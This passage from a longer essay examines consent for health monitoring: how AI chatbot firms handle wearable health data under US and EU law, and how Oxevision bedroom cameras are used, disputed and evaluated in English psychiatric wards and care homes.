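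The interviewees got better explanations than most users do. They watched a seven-minute video, which the interviewer paused at set points to check that they understood. But they had worn sensors only in a laboratory, so they had to imagine continuous monitoring. The interviews also took place in 2023, before companies began connecting watches to chatbots.

Neither study formally tested whether people understood an agreement they had accepted. In the best-known test of that kind, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up for an invented social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required their first-born child as payment. There seems to be no equally good test of people connecting a watch to a health assistant. They may take more care with medical data, but having to get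 past a setup screen before they can get an answer also encourages them to agree quickly.

### What US law covers

HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers, the clearing houses that process their transactions, and companies that handle data for them. Because coverage depends on who holds the data, the same heart-rate reading can be protected in one place and not in another. It usually isn't covered on the watch maker's servers. It is covered once a doctor adds it to the medical record, but not in a copy of that record that the patient sends to a consumer chatbot. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* help page states that the consumer service doesn't offer the agreement that HIPAA requires from companies handling data for a hospital. OpenAI sells separate products for that purpose.

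Extending HIPAA to every app would still allow health information to be disclosed without the patient's consent. Evans counts twenty-three HIPAA rules that permit such disclosure, often in a form that identifies the patient. These rules suit hospitals, where staff already have duties of confidentiality under state law, but she argues against simply applying them to home health tools.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fills part of the gap. It can act against companies that break their own privacy promises, and its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users when someone obtains their identifiable health data without authorisation. Since 2024 the rule's definition of a breach has explicitly included a company sharing data without the user's permission. The FTC had already used the rule in 2023 against Premom, an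 ovulation-tracking app, for disclosing users' health data to other companies. In the FTC's view, the rule can also cover health information inferred from ordinary data such as purchases. But a duty to report unauthorised sharing does little for Maya if the developer never shares its pregnancy estimate.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, comes much closer to covering her case. It defines collecting health data to include inferring it, and it covers health information that an algorithm derives from non-health data. A company needs consent to collect health data for a stated purpose, unless the data is necessary for a service the person requested. Sharing the data needs separate consent, selling it needs a signed authorisation that expires after a year, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The state's attorney general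 has given a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as an example of protected data. People can sue under the law.

If Maya lives in Washington, the app would therefore need her consent for the pregnancy estimate, because it doesn't need that estimate to count her steps. If she lives in a state without such a law, she may have to rely on the FTC. Nevada has a similar law but doesn't let individuals sue. National companies often name these states in their privacy policies. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* lists information that may be used to infer health data as a type of consumer health data.

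### How European law treats an inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data whoever holds it, including watch makers and hospitals. Consent must be specific, informed, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Health data has extra protection, and a company can't process it without explicit consent or another exception listed in the law, such as medical care.

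A step count on its own may not be health data. In 2015 the EU's privacy regulators advised that raw sensor data becomes health data when someone can use it to draw conclusions about a person's health. Under that advice, the conclusions are also health data even if they are wrong, so a false pregnancy estimate would have the same protection as a true one.

The EU's Court of Justice has since taken a broad view as well. In 2022 it ruled that information can be sensitive if it indirectly reveals something sensitive. The case concerned a spouse's or partner's name, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation. In 2024 the court ruled that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer may be buying them for someone else.

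It is still unclear how far this goes. If data counts as health data whenever a good enough model could infer an illness from it, nearly every location trace and step count would qualify. A narrower test would cover data only when the company intends to make the inference, but that leaves data unprotected until someone decides to use it. Deeney and colleagues also note that gaps in enforcement and public misunderstanding persist under the GDPR, so Europeans cannot always exercise their stronger legal rights.

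### OpenAI's changing rules on connected health data

OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles connected health data several times in 2026. Besides keeping health information out of other chats, it promised in January not to train its models on it, as Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) reported. The later changes affected two of the four permissions:

| Date | When ChatGPT may use connected data | Training on conversations that use it |
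|---|---|---|
| January | In a separate health area | No |
| July 23 | In any chat, asking each time by default | No, whatever the user's settings |
| September | In any chat; new connections default to "Allow low-risk actions" | No, whatever the user's settings |
| November 19 | In any chat, with the same default | Yes, if the user's training setting is on |

The September default comes after "Allow read actions" in a menu that runs from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", so it probably lets ChatGPT read connected data without asking each time. After that change, an earlier version of OpenAI's help page still contained the July promise on training, but the promise disappeared with OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19.

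OpenAI still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced records or use them to target advertisements. But it can now use conversations that refer to those records, and content derived from the records, to improve its models. Suppose a user asks why her resting heart rate has risen from 58 to 71 since August, and ChatGPT replies that pregnancy is one possible reason. OpenAI can use that conversation, including both heart rates and the inference, even though it doesn't train on her synced table of heart rates.

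The user can prevent this by turning off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, it is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains that opting out covers only new conversations. Even after opting out, if a user gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation.

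This arrangement is voluntary, since people can turn the switch off and keep the service, but it does worse on the other conditions. Anyone who read the July promise and didn't check again is now misinformed. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, points out that the switch covers all of a user's chats, so users can't allow training on their recipes and refuse it for their health. OpenAI says only that it may send users an extra notice of important changes. It is also unclear from OpenAI's notice whether conversations from before November 19 are included. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly loosening their privacy terms for data they already held could be unfair or deceptive.

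OpenAI's stated reason for training on health conversations is to make ChatGPT a more capable health assistant, and real conversations could well help. In some, the disabled users whose data is missing from most research might correct the chatbot about their own bodies. A single conversation is unlikely to be recognisable in a finished model, although OpenAI may review some content. A separate setting for health conversations, off by default, would let willing users contribute without including people who never noticed they could opt out.

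Other companies have made promises similar to OpenAI's earlier ones. MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health in the US* (2026) reported in January that Anthropic's users had to opt in, could choose what to share and could revoke access, and that Anthropic didn't train on the health data. Companies can generally revise such policies after people have shared their data, as Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* notes.

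### Better consent, or limits on use?

Designers can improve consent in three ways, each fixing a different problem. The first, layered consent, puts the main facts on one short screen, with the details underneath. It helps people who would never open a long policy, provided the company puts the surprising part on the first screen. In Maya's app, the surprising part is the pregnancy estimate rather than the step counter.

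With repeated consent, the developer asks users again when something changes. This suits continuous sensing, because people can't foresee every use of their data on the day they buy a watch. But asking too often teaches people to click without thinking. Apple's researchers tested their behavioural model on 57 health-related tasks, and few people would read a separate request for each. It would be better to group the tasks, for example into heart problems, mental health and reproduction, and ask again only when the developer adds a new group, recipient or use for training.

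Withdrawing consent works well for data collection but much less well for what happens to the data afterward. If someone disconnects a source from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything already quoted in a chat stays until the user deletes the chat. Deletion does remove one copy, so Paubox goes too far in calling the loss of protection permanent from the moment the data moves, though the claim is closer to the truth for data used in training. Regulators can sometimes force a company to destroy algorithms built on illegally collected data, as the FTC did in 2022 with the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, but an ordinary user who withdraws consent cannot.

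The law can instead forbid certain uses of data, whatever the person has signed. Since 2008, US law has barred health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums and employers from using it to hire or fire, though it doesn't cover life insurance. A similar rule could stop employers and insurers from using health inferences from wearables. Maya would then have less to fear from an estimate she never knew about, whether or not she had read the terms.

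Such limits also protect people who can't bargain. A consent requirement protects a worker less the more she needs the job, because she will agree to almost anything to keep it. Evans adds that consent can distort research, because some groups agree more readily than others and models trained on their data may work badly for everyone else. Strong limits on harmful uses might make more people willing to take part.

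There are good objections to banning uses of the data. A broad ban could block uses that people want, such as an insurer paying for a watch that detects falls. Lawmakers have to anticipate the harmful uses, and breaches can be hard to prove when an employer can give another reason for not hiring someone. Some people also object to the inference itself, even if nobody acts on it. The teenagers and parents who wanted a pause button wanted it partly so that some moments would go unrecorded.

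Consent and firm limits work best for different permissions. People can judge fairly well whether they want a device to record them or look for a particular illness, so consent should decide those questions. They are much worse at judging what a stranger will do with a copy of their data or what a model will learn from it, so sharing and training need firm limits as well as consent. Neither approach helps much against a thief or a court order. In those cases, Maya is best protected if the developer never makes the inference or if it never leaves her phone.

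## Consent in hospital wards, care homes and shared rooms

The people who install a room sensor often decide on behalf of the people it records. The owner of a watch can take it off, but a detained patient can't leave the room that contains the sensor, a man with dementia may not know what the box on his ceiling does, and a visitor may never notice the sensor.

### Opt-in, opt-out and best interests

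An opt-in rule keeps a sensor off until the person agrees to it, while an opt-out rule keeps it on until the person objects. The rules differ only for people who don't state a clear preference. On a psychiatric ward, that may include anyone who is frightened, sedated or too unwell to read a leaflet.

A best-interests decision is one that other people make for someone who lacks the mental capacity to make it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that every adult has capacity. A person lacks it for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up or communicate a choice. Capacity is assessed for each decision at the time it needs to be made. Someone who can't manage their savings may still be able to decide whether to have a camera in their bedroom, and someone too distressed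 to discuss the camera at midnight may be able to decide the next morning.

Anyone making a best-interests decision has to consider the person's wishes, feelings and values, consult those close to them where practicable, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose. Improved safety is therefore not enough to justify a camera if the person has always hated cameras and a pressure mat would be sufficient.

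The Mental Health Act allows hospitals to hold and treat some people against their will, but many of them still have the capacity to make other decisions. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and care services in England. Under its *Brief guide* to contactless monitoring, hospitals should consider a detained patient's views and follow the principles in the Act's code of practice. For other patients, they should consider consent or a best-interests assessment. Considering someone's views is a weaker duty than obtaining their agreement, so detained patients have less power to refuse monitoring.

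Consent to care also differs from the legal basis for handling data. NHS bodies usually rely on their duty to provide care, not consent, when they process health records. Under human rights law, an intrusion into someone's private life has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, so a hospital could be entitled to store a pulse reading but lack a good enough reason to film the patient.

### What Oxevision detects and shows

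Oxevision is an infrared camera system for psychiatric bedrooms. Its maker, Oxehealth, became LIO in 2025, and many people now call the system LIO too. The BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units* explains that the system estimates pulse from "micro-blushes", changes in skin colour too slight for the eye to see. It estimates breathing from the rise and fall of the chest. It also tracks movement and sends alerts about unusual activity to staff computers and tablets.

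The camera's main appeal is at night, when staff have to check that patients are safe, sometimes several times an hour. Opening a door or shining a torch can wake someone who badly needs sleep, but with the camera a nurse can measure pulse and breathing rate from outside the room.

Staff can also open live, unblurred video of the patient on handheld and wall monitors at any time, according to Williamson (2026) in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*. The BBC reports a 15-second limit on clear video. Both may be right, since staff could open the video repeatedly for 15 seconds at a time. Patients wash, dress and cry in these rooms, which are often their only private space.

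The exact prevalence of the system is unclear. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry* cites data showing that half of England's mental health trusts have used it, while Weaver (2026), in *ICO watchdog opens inquiry into cameras in mental health patients’ bedrooms*, puts current use at 40%. Some trusts have stopped using it, which may explain the difference.

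### Different trusts, different consent rules

Much of what is public about Oxevision comes from the Lampard Inquiry, a statutory inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex between 2000 and 2023. To compare Essex with other places, the Inquiry asked several NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, how they used the system. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence*, a paper from July 2026, covers four of them. The table adds the Essex trust's current rule:

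| Trust | Where it uses Oxevision | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Essex Partnership | Inpatient wards | Off until the patient gives informed consent (since 2026) |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 mental health wards | Off until the patient agrees, but clinicians can override a patient who lacks capacity |
| North East London (NELFT) | Seclusion and section 136 rooms | On by default |
| East London | Seclusion areas only | Staff don't always ask, and a patient can't opt out unless clinicians agree |
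| South London and Maudsley | No longer uses it | Staff didn't seek consent |

Seclusion means keeping a patient alone in a locked room, usually because staff fear violence. Section 136 rooms are for people the police bring in during a mental health crisis.

NELFT has changed its rules several times. It first piloted the camera system in a seclusion suite in 2021. Under its first procedure, staff had to tell patients about the system but didn't need their consent, and if a patient objected, the team would turn it off only "if clinically safe to do so". By October 2023, the rule was that bedroom cameras stayed off unless the patient opted in. The trust then installed the system in more wards.

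NELFT asked an internal team to review the system in 2025, when the contract was up for renewal. The reviewers recommended ending its use in all patient bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere. They found too little evidence that it achieved its aims, and they had concerns about safety and the effect on personal care. They also found little evidence that patients' consent was fully informed, voluntary and free from coercion. The opt-in rule had been in place for well over a year by then, but it had not resolved the problem of consent, since patients who want to go home may agree to monitoring in order to appear cooperative.

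NELFT stopped using the cameras in most wards. But in January 2026, another internal paper recommended keeping them, with stronger oversight, in seclusion and section 136 rooms, where they remain on by default. Patients can't refuse the cameras in these rooms, although they could in the wards where the trust stopped using them. There is a case for keeping them there, but it is clinical and doesn't rest on the patient's consent. Measuring a violent patient's pulse by hand may require several staff to hold the patient down.

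East London's practical reason for not always asking for consent is that patients in seclusion are often too distressed to discuss it, and trying could upset them further or delay the monitoring. That doesn't explain why staff couldn't ask on admission, when many patients could say what they would want if they later became very unwell.

Oxford Health has done the opposite of NELFT. It started with six rooms in 2017 and has had an opt-in rule throughout. A report on the pilot called for "greater transparency and openness from the supplier" and noted that the trust had to suspend testing twice, once over governance and security. The trust still expanded the system in 2022 and again from 2024. Williamson reports that one trust, apparently Oxford Health, has spent more than £2.4 million on it. Feedback from its staff and patients was generally positive, although the loss of some of the trust's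 computer systems limited what its evaluation could measure.

Oxford's rule is opt-in, but clinicians can turn the camera on against a patient's wishes if the patient lacks capacity and they think it is in the patient's best interests. In seclusion, staff can use it without consent only if the whole clinical team agrees and the patient lacks capacity, is refusing physical checks or poses a significant risk to others. These conditions at least require staff to think about the individual.

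From 2019 to 2022, a woman whom the Inquiry calls Patient A lived alone in a specially arranged unit with the system in every area. The South London and Maudsley trust decided under the Mental Capacity Act that this was in her best interests, so that staff could check her vital signs with less risk to themselves. Reducing risk to staff is a legitimate aim, but it benefits a patient only indirectly. A best-interests decision should also explain what the patient herself gains, such as fewer struggles with staff.

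### Miss B's complaint

The rules matter only if staff follow them. Williamson (2026), in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts*, describes the case of Miss B, a former inpatient in Essex who complained to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman. In spring 2026 the Ombudsman partly upheld her complaint. It found that the Essex trust had failed to:

- seek her consent
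- give her adequate information about the system
- turn the camera off when asked
- keep records that explained how staff used the system in her care

The Ombudsman concluded that the monitoring had worsened her anxiety, vulnerability and fear. It told the trust to pay her £925, and the trust apologised.

A 2025 review of how the trust handled consent had already given only "limited assurance", according to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026). Stop Oxevision, a campaign group led by people who have been patients on such wards, reports that after the Ombudsman's decision the trust considered pausing the system but chose to continue with new controls. The camera now stays off unless the patient gives informed consent.

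Rachel Harger, a lawyer for the campaign, argues that other trusts could face similar complaints. An Ombudsman's decision doesn't bind later cases as a court ruling can, and £925 is too little to deter a trust that has spent millions. But the four failures are basic, and any trust could check its own records for them.

### Does the system make patients safer?

LIO says Oxevision flagged 935 ligature incidents (a form of self-harm that can be fatal) and 436 other self-harm events on the Essex trust's wards. If staff would have missed even a few of the most serious ones, the system has saved lives.

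The figures can't show whether that happened. As with alerts from a watch, a hospital also needs to know how many alarms were false, how many incidents the system missed, and roughly how many the staff would have found on their ordinary rounds. The company also gives a larger figure, 1,774 incidents in which it says the system helped staff respond to a risk of serious harm, but that figure has the same weakness.

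The Lampard Inquiry (2026) asked two statisticians at the University of Oxford, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to assess comparative studies of Oxevision. They reviewed 45 papers and found no randomised trial of the system in a mental health hospital. They concluded that the evidence gave it only "limited and cautious support".

Most of the reviewed safety studies compared wards before and after cameras were installed. One covered 31 patients on a single intensive care ward for men. It reported fewer assaults and less use of sedating drugs, but the fall in assaults in bedrooms, where the cameras were, was not statistically significant. The study had no comparison ward, so a change in patients or staff could also explain its results. Two of its authors worked for Oxehealth.

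The best-known result is a 44% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm, reported in a 2024 study by Ndebele and co-authors. The study covered one women's ward and one men's ward at a trust in Coventry and Warwickshire. If the starting rate is set at 100 for both the Oxevision wards and the comparison wards, the rate fell to 78 in the Oxevision wards and must have risen to about 139 in the comparison wards, because 78 is 44% below 139.

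Self-harm on the monitored wards fell by 22%, which was not statistically significant, and the rest of the reported 44% reduction came from an unexplained rise on the comparison wards. If the comparison wards showed what would have happened without cameras, 44% is the right figure. But the researchers didn't assign the wards at random, and with so few wards, one or two very unwell patients could change the result. Chua and co-authors argued in a published response that the 44% figure exaggerated the effect, and the Oxford statisticians thought the criticism fair.

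A meta-analysis combines several studies, which can reveal an effect that each is too small to detect alone. Kekic and co-authors published one in 2023, but the journal retracted it because some of them worked for Oxehealth and hadn't said so in the conflicts of interest section. They had listed the company in their affiliations, but the journal hid those from the reviewers. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. A retraction for this reason doesn't show that the numbers were wrong.

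An extended version, which appeared in 2026, uses incident reports from six trusts and covers self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquillisation. Stop Oxevision lists among its papers a critique, apparently of this analysis, which argues that the system had no statistically significant association with four of five safety measures. A non-significant result could mean that the system has no effect or that the study was too small to find one. Combining more trusts enlarges the sample but does not remove a bias that all the studies share. If trusts tend to install cameras after an unusually bad year, incidents will probably fall afterwards in all of them, even if the cameras have no effect.

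*Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), an independent review by the research company SQW for the CQC, gives only slightly more support. SQW examined 68 documents, interviewed 11 people and found limited evidence on self-harm, most of it from one study that reported reductions of 44% and 48%. These match the figures from Coventry and Warwickshire, so the review doesn't independently confirm them. It also cites one trust's report of a 26% fall in the use of restraint across four intensive care wards. Patients' accounts in the review suggest that cameras could increase self-harm or change its form.

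The statisticians told the Inquiry that a randomised trial could allocate either patients or whole wards to have the system or not. Patients could still refuse the camera. It's hard to see why nobody has run such a trial in the nearly ten years since Oxford's pilot began.

### Deaths, muted alerts and patients' accounts

Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died on an Essex ward in April 2021. Nina Ali, a lawyer who represents her family, says that staff muted alerts from the Oxevision monitoring system and left Elise alone for nearly 30 minutes. Sophie Alderman, who was 27, died by suicide in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her illness involved a fear of being spied on. Her mother says there was no clear record that Sophie had understood the camera or consented to it, and believes the camera worsened her paranoia.

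EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* reports that five patients under Oxevision monitoring at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. Nobody knows how many would have died without the cameras, and the maker's figure of 935 incidents lacks the same comparison. Hospitals may also monitor the patients they worry about most.

The individual cases are more informative because they show how the system can fail. An alert helps only if somebody responds, and staff who hear too many may turn the volume down. A nurse who has just seen a normal pulse on a screen may feel less need to enter the room. Trusts' policies generally prohibit replacing in-person visits with the camera, but families' lawyers argue that this happened in practice. Louise Borton, a ward manager and matron in Essex, said in evidence that the system "negatively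 impacted inpatient mental health care", according to the Lampard Inquiry's *Opening Statement of Counsel to the Inquiry* (2026). Another nurse said she got little guidance and no immediate training when she joined a unit that used it.

Some patients have called the cameras "creepy", while Oxford Health reports mostly favourable feedback. People who complain to a campaign are likely to have had worse experiences than average, and people who answer a hospital's survey may be reluctant to criticise the staff who decide when they can leave. Average opinion would also be a poor guide to how an individual patient will react. Someone who sleeps through the night for the first time in weeks could reasonably be grateful for the camera, while someone with paranoia about surveillance could find it very distressing.

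### Can consent justify a camera without a clinical reason?

Harger argues that "consent is not a cure-all". In her view, patients can meaningfully consent only to something clinically justified and properly explained, so asking them to agree to round-the-clock filming without a good reason is a formality.

Consent to monitoring can be valid without a clinical reason, as it is when people choose to wear sleep trackers. A patient might also want a camera just to avoid being woken, even if it doesn't prevent self-harm.

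The argument works better in a hospital. Doctors are supposed to offer a treatment only if they judge that it is likely to help, and consent then protects the patient's right to refuse it. Patients also tend to assume that anything a nurse proposes has been judged likely to help. If it hasn't, they have agreed on the basis of a false belief. And if staff plan to override a refusal, consent can't justify the camera, so the clinical reason must justify it alone.

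LIO replies that "unmonitored bedrooms introduce immediate, severe risks to vulnerable patients". Patients do die in hospital bedrooms, and privacy is of little use to a patient who dies. But staff are supposed to monitor rooms without Oxevision by checking them in person, so the choice is between in-person checks alone and in-person checks with a camera.

Those checks can be poor. Dawn Low, a reporter who worked undercover on Essex wards in 2022, described agency staff sleeping or using their phones when they were supposed to be observing patients. This partly supports LIO's case, since a camera can keep monitoring patients when staff don't. But the same staff have to answer its alerts, and if they neglect their rounds, they may neglect the tablets too. The money spent on the system could instead pay for more nurses.

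An opt-in rule also makes the safety argument harder to defend. It leaves the camera off for everyone who declines, including those at the highest risk, which is odd if the camera is vital. If staff can keep those patients safe without it, they can probably do the same for others. Hospitals can rightly answer that many useful treatments are optional, but then they should describe the camera as a helpful extra, not as something patients need to stay alive.

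The case for monitoring is strongest when the reason is specific and temporary. A man who has just had a heavy dose of a sedative needs someone to watch his breathing for several hours, and a camera may be gentler than repeated handling. That doesn't justify filming the patient next door, or the same man a week later. Newer systems use radar and show staff a dot or a stick figure, so patients wouldn't be seen undressed. These systems would still record where someone was all night, and staff could rely on them too heavily, as they could with cameras.

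### What the Inquiry and the regulators have decided

In December 2025, lawyers for families and former patients asked the Lampard Inquiry's chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, for an interim recommendation that the Essex trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms within three months. She said in January that she wanted more evidence first. The Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* notice lists a hearing from October 5 on the use of Oxevision and, separately, resuscitation. On October 20, the families' lawyers asked her to recommend suspending the system across England.

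Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* raised the prospect of a quick decision, but by early December 2026 Baroness Lampard appears not to have made any interim recommendation on Oxevision. If she makes one, trusts won't have a legal duty to follow it, although ignoring it would be difficult.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened an investigation into the company in June 2026, after campaigners asked it to examine whether patients' data was being collected, used and stored lawfully. It doesn't seem to have published any findings yet. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) says that NHS England referred ten trusts to the CQC after the campaign reviewed their practices, and complains that each official body has tended to leave the matter to another. NSUN's *The Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks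 of for-profit surveillance tech*, from a network of people who have used mental health services, calls for all settings to stop using the system immediately.

### People with dementia, at home and in care homes

The Mental Capacity Act also applies when families or care homes in England and Wales use sensors to monitor people with dementia. If a woman can still decide whether she wants a sensor in her kitchen, the decision is hers, even if her children think it unwise. If she can't, someone she appointed under a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare may decide for her. Otherwise, whoever arranges the care has to make a best-interests decision. Many families don't realise that sons and daughters have no automatic right to choose.

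Dementia usually gets worse slowly, so families can ask someone with an early diagnosis which sensors she would accept later, who may see the data, and what would make her want the sensors removed. Psychiatric wards often lack this chance to ask in advance. Her agreement shouldn't be treated as permanent. If she covers the camera with a towel every evening, that is evidence about her wishes, even if she signed a consent form three years ago.

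Researchers have asked relatives and staff about monitoring more often than they have people with dementia. An exception is a 2015 Dutch study by Alistair Niemeijer and colleagues, who observed residents with dementia or intellectual disabilities. Electronic tags and sensors let some residents move around more freely than locked doors would have, though some residents got lost. Others resisted the technology because they felt stigmatised, missed having company or disliked being watched. The same sensor can therefore increase or reduce someone's freedom, depending on what it replaces.

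Trials have mostly been disappointing. The English ATTILA trial (Gathercole et al., 2021) included 495 people with dementia living at home. They received either a full package of assistive technology and remote monitoring or a basic one, with items such as smoke alarms and pendant alarms. Over two years, the full package didn't significantly delay the move into residential care. The packages varied from person to person, so the trial can't rule out a benefit from a particular sensor.

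Two large hospital trials tested alarms that sound when a patient gets out of bed or a chair. Neither was limited to people with dementia. In England, Opinder Sahota and colleagues found no significant reduction in bedside falls among 1,839 older patients. In the US, Ronald Shorr and colleagues persuaded some hospital units to use bed alarms much more, but falls didn't decrease. A patient can fall before a nurse reaches the room. An alarm might still shorten the time a patient spends on the floor, which matters a lot if they are frail.

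Oxevision has had more hopeful results on two dementia wards in Coventry and Warwickshire. Wright and Singh compared the 12 months before installation with the 22 months after it, and reported fewer falls at night and fewer trips to the emergency department. The hours staff spent on close observation dropped by 71%, but the researchers didn't analyse that figure further because the hospital had changed its policy in the meantime. The Oxford statisticians rated the evidence as weak because the study was small and had no comparison group. The results are a good reason to run a proper trial, but they do little to justify putting a camera above every bed in a care home.

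### Room-mates, visitors and staff

A resident can't consent to a sensor on behalf of the person in the next bed. A camera may film both people, a microphone will record both sides of a conversation, and a radar unit may mix up their breathing. Each person needs to consent or have their own best-interests decision, and the benefit to one doesn't justify recording the other.

Illinois law has allowed nursing home residents to install their own cameras since 2016, but a room-mate has to consent in writing and can set conditions, such as turning the camera away from their bed. If the room-mate refuses, the home has to make a reasonable attempt to move one of them. A relative can sometimes consent for a resident who doesn't understand the camera, but not if the resident objects to it. This gives such an objection more weight than it has in English law, under which a best-interests decision can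 override it.

Visitors are usually told about monitoring rather than asked for consent. The CQC expects hospitals to tell patients and staff about contactless monitoring, for example with clear signs giving the name and contact details of the person in charge. A sign is less fair to a husband visiting his wife than to a plumber, because the husband can avoid the sensor only by not seeing her, and he may want to talk to her about something private. Switching the sensor off during visits would solve most of the problem, but staff would have to remember to switch it back on.

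Care workers spend whole shifts in these rooms. The UK's data regulator advises employers not to rely on workers' consent in most cases, because employees often can't refuse freely. An employer needs another legal basis and has to explain what it records and who can watch. Recordings can protect staff from false accusations and residents from abuse, and the CQC accepts that video may help to corroborate an allegation in exceptional circumstances. Routinely using the video to check how fast a nurse works would be a different purpose, which neither the nurse nor the patient agreed to when the hospital said the camera was for measuring breathing.
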